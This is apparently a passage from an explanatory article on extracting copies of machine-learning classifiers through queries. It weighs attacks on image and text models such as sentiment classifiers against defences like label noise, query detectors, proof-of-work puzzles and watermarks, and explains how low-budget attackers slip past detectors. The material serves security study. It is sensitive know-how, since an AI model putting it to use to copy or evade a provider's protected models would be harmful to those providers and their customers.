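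Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) report in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* that the original test of step 4 also relied on access to the network's internal values. To find the signs, the original method walks along the boundary from each of 100 to 1,000 bends, which takes many additional queries. Ito and colleagues instead compare the boundary's directions on the two sides of bends the attacker has already found, which usually takes no extra queries. In a test on a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, 50 bends per neuron gave the right sign for 506 of 510 neurons.

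They then carried out the whole attack using only hard labels. The target networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each (64 or 96 in total) and were trained on pictures of handwritten digits or clothing. The copies gave the same label as the targets on more than 98% of 100,000 test inputs. Those inputs were random numbers drawn from a bell curve, so the figure doesn't directly measure how often the copies and targets agree on pictures like those used in training.

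A few hundred queries are too few to extract even these small networks. A picture in these collections has 784 pixels. To measure the boundary's direction at one point, the attacker can move slightly along each of 783 directions and find the boundary again each time. If each search takes 30 halvings, for an accuracy of about one part in a billion, the measurement takes about 23,500 queries, and each bend requires two such measurements.

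Greater depth can also make the attack harder. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) shows that a single neuron that is almost always active can block the attack until the attacker recovers its weights. Recovering them directly requires observing the neuron switch off, which becomes exponentially harder as networks get deeper. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up the sorting of bends by several orders of magnitude, which saves computing time but doesn't make the bends easier to find.

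The attacks also depend on conditions that don't hold for text. Ito and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the number of layers and neurons, can send any list of real numbers, and is attacking a fully connected ReLU network that calculates with high precision. Words are discrete, so an attacker can't change a review by tiny amounts to follow the boundary. BERT isn't a fully connected ReLU network. Its layers multiply together numbers calculated from different words, so its boundary isn't made of flat pieces that meet at sharp bends.

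### The cost of checking a copy

An attacker who has trained a copy still doesn't know how often it agrees with the target. They can measure this by sending the target a random sample of new reviews. The texts used for training won't do, because the copy has already learned those answers. To estimate an agreement of a to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, the sample needs about

n = 1.96² × a × (1 − a) / m²

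texts. For an agreement of 85% and a margin of five percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.0025, or 196 queries, as many as some of the attacks themselves. A margin of two points takes about 1,225.

Test queries come out of the same budget. Judging by MeaeQ's results on SST-2, an attacker with 536 queries who sets aside about 200 for testing would lose about two points of agreement, but could then measure agreement to within five points.

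Cross-validation avoids the extra queries. The attacker divides 200 answers into five groups, trains a copy on four of them, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until every group has been used for testing. But the result describes copies trained on 160 answers instead of 200, and if the texts came from Wikipedia, it measures agreement on Wikipedia sentences, not on reviews.

Detecting a complete failure takes far fewer queries. Suppose the attacker tests 20 reviews, half of them positive according to the target, and accepts the copy if it agrees with the target on at least 14. A copy that guesses at random would pass about 6% of the time, and one with 85% agreement would fail about 2% of the time. The check is useful at the smallest budgets, where some copies learn almost nothing.

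The attacker can also save queries when comparing the copy with a free public classifier. They run both on a large collection of reviews, which requires no queries, and send the target only reviews on which the two disagree. The target's label must match exactly one of them. Suppose the copy matches on 35 of 50 such reviews. If both classifiers matched the target equally often, the chance of the copy doing at least that well would be only about 1 in 300. If the two disagree on 12% of all reviews, the copy agrees with the target more often by about 0.12 × (0.70 − 0.30), or 4.8 percentage points.

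## What can a provider do against so few queries?

Researchers have mostly tested their defences on attackers who send thousands of queries, and several of these defences take effect only after the first few hundred. Most of the defences also make the service worse for honest customers, which Zhao and colleagues call a critical trade-off.

### Returning less

The simplest defence is to return the label without a score. This hinders an attacker most when the target is linear. With 64 features, an attacker can recover the weights from 65 scores, whereas Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed 900 hard labels. The same applies to a linear final layer on a frozen encoder.

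Withholding scores does less to protect other neural classifiers. It made almost no difference to Krishna and colleagues' SST-2 copy, though they sent tens of thousands of queries. *PRADA* (2018), a study of attacks on image classifiers and defences against them, compares copies made with and without scores, using 50 to 500 queries to a classifier of handwritten digits. Scores raised the copies' agreement with the target by at most three points.

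Scores made more difference to misleading images made using the copy. With 500 queries, 65% of these images also fooled the target if the copy had learned from scores, compared with 48% if it had learned from labels. Hiding scores therefore seems to protect better against evasion than against someone copying the classifier to avoid paying for it.

Returning only labels also makes the classifier less useful to honest customers. For example, a company could no longer have an employee read every review with a probability near 0.5. As a compromise, the provider can round the probabilities. Two decimals are enough for that company, but they still let an attacker estimate most word weights well. One decimal hides much more, because a reported 0.9 could mean any log-odds from 1.73 to 2.94.

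A provider can also distort the scores while keeping the more probable label on top, so that customers who use only the label notice no change. *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker can undo this by keeping the label and ignoring the scores. Distorted scores therefore protect the target no better than returning no scores.

### Noise near the boundary

To go further, the provider has to return some wrong labels. *BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019) does this only near the decision boundary, because an attacker's search ends up there and most customers' queries lie further away.

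Their method defines a zone containing every input within a chosen distance of the boundary. The provider returns the target's real label for inputs outside the zone and flips the label with a fixed probability for inputs inside it. To check whether an input is in the zone, the provider moves it by the chosen distance in both directions along each feature and sees whether the label changes. With 113 features, as in one of their tests, this takes up to 226 extra runs of the model per query. A provider with a text classifier could use the score instead, for example by treating every text with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 as in the zone.

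The method's guarantee concerns any two inputs in the zone. Even after seeing both noisy answers, the attacker should hardly be able to tell whether the two true labels are the same:

e^(−ε) ≤ P(same true label | both answers) / P(different true labels | both answers) ≤ e^ε

The provider chooses ε. If it is 0.01, the ratio must lie between 0.99 and 1.01. The flip probability that achieves this is

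q = 1/2 − √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε)

which gives 22% for an ε of 0.64, 40% for 0.08 and 46% for 0.01. At 46%, an answer from inside the zone is little better than a coin toss.

The guarantee applies to only two answers at a time, so it doesn't rule out an attacker learning more from many inputs together. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless present it as a limit that holds for any number of queries.

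The 16 swaps between the two invented film reviews show how the noise affects a halving search. Suppose the zone covers every text whose total is within 0.5 of the threshold. The totals after nine and thirteen swaps are 0.9 and −1.5, so those labels are reliable, but the labels after ten, eleven and twelve swaps are not. The attacker can still find two texts with reliable, opposite labels, but they are four edits apart instead of one.

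Zheng and colleagues tested the defence on logistic regressions and small neural networks trained on mushroom descriptions and census records. The attacker used up to 20,000 queries to search for the boundary. With an ε of 0.01 and the widest zone, the defence lowered the copies' agreement with the target by up to 12% on inputs inside the zone. But it had no significant effect below about 5,000 queries, probably because a copy made from fewer answers is already unreliable near the boundary.

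The provider returned the real label for over 80% of queries in three of the four tests, and for a smaller share with the logistic regression trained on census records. These figures seem to come from the attacker's own queries, which cluster near the boundary, so ordinary customers might see fewer wrong labels. Narrower zones preserved more real labels but protected the boundary less.

The defence would hardly affect an attacker who sends only ordinary reviews. If 5% of reviews fall in the zone and the provider flips 46% of their labels, about five of 200 answers are wrong, for the attacker and honest customers alike. The defence therefore does little against a copy like MeaeQ's, which learns from texts chosen without searching for the boundary.

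### Repeated queries

If the provider generates new noise for every query, the attacker can send the same text several times and take the majority label. Suppose each answer is wrong with probability q, independently of the others. To keep the chance of a wrong majority below d, it is enough to send the text

n = ln(1/d) / (2 × (0.5 − q)²)

times, rounded up. The table applies this to a single answer and to a halving search with eight steps, allowing a 5% chance of error in each case. For the search, that 5% has to cover all eight steps.

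| Chance that an answer is wrong | Queries for one reliable answer | Queries for an eight-step search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 128 |
| 0.3 | 38 | 512 |
| 0.4 | 150 | 2,032 |

A budget of 500 queries is enough for 62 such searches without noise, three if a tenth of the answers are wrong, and none if three-tenths are. However, the formula overestimates how many repeated queries are needed. At q = 0.1, a majority of three answers is wrong only 2.8% of the time, and at q = 0.3, a majority of 17 answers is wrong 4% of the time.

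Adding noise to every answer also makes the classifier much less accurate for honest customers. At q = 0.3, a classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 66%. If the provider adds noise only near the boundary, customers lose less accuracy, but the attacker has to repeat only the last few steps of the search.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that an attacker can overcome noise by repeating queries, as long as the noise is fresh each time and every answer is more likely to be right than wrong by some fixed margin. They also tested an algorithm designed for noisy labels on their classifier with 64 features. When 40% of the labels were wrong, it needed 36,546 queries, compared with 900 for their method without noise. At Amazon's prices, this raised the cost from 9 cents to $3.65, which is too little to deter an attacker. But it is also 73 times a budget of 500 queries, so noise can stop an attacker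 whose queries are limited by something other than price.

Zheng and colleagues prevent this by storing the noisy answer and returning it whenever the same text arrives again, so sending a text a hundred times reveals no more than sending it once. If a tenth of the stored answers are wrong, an eight-step search has only a 43% chance of getting eight correct answers, and repeating the queries can't raise that chance. A provider can get the same effect without keeping a record of customers' texts by calculating the noise from the text and a secret key. Both protections depend on which texts the provider counts as the same.

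Some targets' answers vary even without a deliberate defence. A chat model prompted to label reviews may choose its output partly at random, and human moderators can be inconsistent. This variation can help an attacker, because it tends to be greatest for borderline texts. If a model labels a text positive in seven of ten attempts, the attacker has a rough score, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points. A provider can prevent this by always returning the model's most probable label.

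### Switching between classifiers

Another way to vary the answers is to train several classifiers and choose one at random for each query. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, calculate how much this can hurt an attacker. Suppose two classifiers disagree on a share s of inputs, and the provider uses the first with probability p. Even with unlimited data, the best copy the attacker can choose will differ from the provider's answers on a share

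s × min(p, 1 − p)

of inputs. If the classifiers disagree on 10% of reviews and the provider uses them equally often, this is 5%. That is small compared with the errors of a copy made from a few hundred answers, which typically disagrees with its target on 13% to 20% of film reviews anyway.

The defence also works worst when the classifiers are good, since two accurate classifiers can't disagree often. Vorobeychik and Li tested it on Enron emails by training two classifiers on separate sets of features. Switching randomly between them made the copies less accurate, but this advantage shrank when the provider had more training data and the two classifiers became more alike. Random switching also means that a customer who sends the same review twice may get two different labels.

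Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a related defence that answers each query with a new linear classifier drawn from a range of accurate ones. It defeated their methods for composing the most informative queries, but a simpler method that learns from examples without selecting them still worked.

### Looking for an attack in the queries

A provider can also give real answers but watch for customers whose queries look like an attack. The detector in *PRADA* examines one customer's queries at a time:

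1. For each new query, it finds the closest match in a selection of earlier queries with the same label and records the distance between them.
2. Once it has more than 100 distances, it removes the outliers and measures how closely the rest follow a bell curve.
3. If the match is too poor, it raises an alarm.

The reasoning is that distances between honest queries vary naturally, while an attacker who creates new inputs by altering old ones produces many similar distances.

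In tests on handwritten digits, the detector raised an alarm after 120 to 140 queries for two attacks of this kind. On road signs, it took 430 to 550 queries, and it missed one attack at two of the three alarm thresholds. An attack that searched along lines for the boundary sent over 5,000 queries before the alarm, because it began with 5,000 random images.

Most alarms came soon after the attacker switched from ordinary images to altered ones, and by then the copy could already be useful. In the researchers' own attack on the digit classifier, the copy agreed with the classifier 82.9% of the time after the first 100 queries, all ordinary images. An alarm at the 130th query would not have prevented that. On road signs, which have more classes, agreement was only 32.0% at the same stage.

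The researchers tested only images, but a halving search on text also produces a detectable pattern, because successive queries become more and more alike. A single search takes about eight queries, though, which is too few for the detector, since it needs 100 distances. Honest customers also send similar texts, for example when checking every draft of a review. In the road-sign tests, photographs of the same sign from an approaching car caused many false alarms at the strictest threshold.

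Even a detector that rarely raises false alarms can flag many honest customers. At one detection threshold for a road-sign classifier, 0.6% of honest runs of 50 queries triggered an alarm. If the runs are independent, an honest customer who sends 500 queries has about a 6% chance of triggering at least one. If 10,000 customers each sent 500 queries and ten of them were attackers, the provider would flag nearly 600 honest customers.

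Mei and colleagues' detector needs far fewer queries. It keeps the latest 16 or 32 from each account and turns them into vectors with the target's encoder. It then compares the average and spread of those vectors, class by class, with those of the training data. If the difference is too large, the provider returns a random label. The check adds less than five milliseconds per query.

They compared the detectors on five image classifiers, setting each to accept 95% of honest queries. Their detector then accepted at most 4.8% of the attackers' queries, while their version of PRADA accepted between 18% and 96%. When the honest images came from a different source than the training data, it still accepted at most 5.8% of the attackers' queries. With a two-class sentiment classifier, the 5% of honest queries that the detector rejects would get random labels, about half of them wrong.

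With a window of 16 queries, the detector could interrupt a 200-query attack. But it works only if honest queries resemble the training data more than the attacker's queries do. That is plausible when the attacker sends random Wikipedia sentences to a film-review classifier, but not when the attacker sends film reviews. Shafran and colleagues altered targets to give false answers to unfamiliar inputs, but these targets have the same limitation. Mei and colleagues argue that someone with enough suitable data has no need to copy the target, but this again applies only to attackers who want a free classifier.

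*MISLEADER* (2025) also criticizes existing defences for assuming that attackers send unfamiliar inputs. It proposes answering queries with an ensemble of models distilled from the original, a defence that doesn't need this assumption.

A short run of ordinary reviews gives any detector little evidence. Suppose 10% of honest customers' reviews are borderline, compared with 12% of an attacker's. An attacker's 200 queries would typically multiply the odds that the customer is an attacker by only about 1.5. If one customer in 1,000 is an attacker, the odds after 200 queries are still about 1 to 660. After 10,000 queries, the same difference would be overwhelming evidence of an attack.

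If half of the attacker's texts are borderline, 20 queries typically multiply the odds by about 27,000. A provider therefore has a good chance of noticing someone who keeps probing the boundary, but little chance of noticing someone who copies the classifier with a few hundred typical reviews.

### Making queries more expensive

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a defense that makes the customer's computer solve a puzzle before it receives an answer. The computer must find text that, when added to a given string and put through a standard hash function, gives a binary result starting with k zeros. This takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the work, but the provider can check a solution in one step.

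The difficulty of the puzzles depends on how much the customer seems to have learned. To estimate this, the provider trains 50 to 250 models on separate parts of its data and has them vote on every query. A divided vote suggests that the answer reveals more. The provider adds up these estimates for each customer and makes the puzzles harder as the total rises above what it expects from an honest user.

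For 10,000 queries to a digit classifier, the results were:

| Images sent | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 74 seconds | 84 seconds |
| Unrelated photographs | 74 seconds | 21,283 seconds (almost six hours) |

An attacker with suitable images is therefore almost unaffected. In the best attack, which used 8,000 digit images, the time rose only from 59 to 67 seconds, and the copy agreed with the target on 99.6% of test images. But an honest customer with unusual data might have to wait as long as an attacker.

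The delay is also short for anyone who needs few answers. Queries with the unrelated photographs took about two seconds each on average, so 500 would take 18 minutes. The first 500 would take less, because the puzzles start easy. A halving search might get harder puzzles sooner, since texts near the boundary tend to divide the vote, but it would still have to solve only a few hundred.

Higher prices have a similar drawback. To make 500 queries cost $100, a provider would have to charge 20 cents per query, and an honest customer with 100,000 reviews would then pay $20,000. Any charge per query costs high-volume customers more than an attacker who sends few queries.

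Charging for each query works better as a defense if honest users have already paid the cost. If a shop accepts reviews only from people who bought the product, honest reviewers pay nothing extra, but an attacker would need to make a purchase for each query.

### Watermarks in a copy

Watermarking may help a provider prove that extraction happened, though it doesn't prevent it. The provider trains the target to give unexpected answers to secret inputs, then sends those inputs to a suspected copy. If that model gives the same unexpected answers, it is probably a copy.

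For a watermark to work, the copy has to learn it from the attacker's queries. *DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), accepted for the 2026 AAAI conference, explains that many watermarks use inputs quite unlike the target's normal data. An attacker who sends normal data never triggers them, so the copy doesn't learn them. According to the paper, even watermarks built from normal data become weaker when the attacker sees only hard labels.

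Yang and colleagues' watermark combines four shrunken images from different classes into one, and the target is trained to give this composite a label that an ordinary model would be unlikely to choose. On a clothing image dataset, the watermarked target gave the intended label to every composite and lost only 0.06 points of accuracy. They report that the watermark survives extraction better than earlier ones, including with hard labels.

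This design was tested only on images. It doesn't suit a sentiment classifier with just two classes, because any unexpected answer is the opposite label, which an unrelated model may also give by mistake. The provider would need several matching answers to rule out chance.

A provider can mark its answers instead of its model by returning the wrong label for a secret selection of texts, but a few hundred queries may yield very few marked answers. If the provider marks 0.5% of texts, an attacker who sends 200 receives one marked answer on average and has a 37% chance of receiving none.

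If the provider marks 5% of texts by deliberately returning the wrong label, the attacker receives about ten wrong labels. Finding six of those ten errors in another model would be strong evidence that it was copied. An unrelated model with a 10% chance of making each error would match six or more only about once in 7,000 cases. But every honest customer would also get the wrong label for one text in twenty.

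The provider also needs access to the copy to check it for a watermark. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that watermarks offer no protection if the attacker keeps the copy secret or uses it only to prepare attacks on the target. For example, someone who wants to get reviews past a shop's filter can run the copy privately on their own computer.
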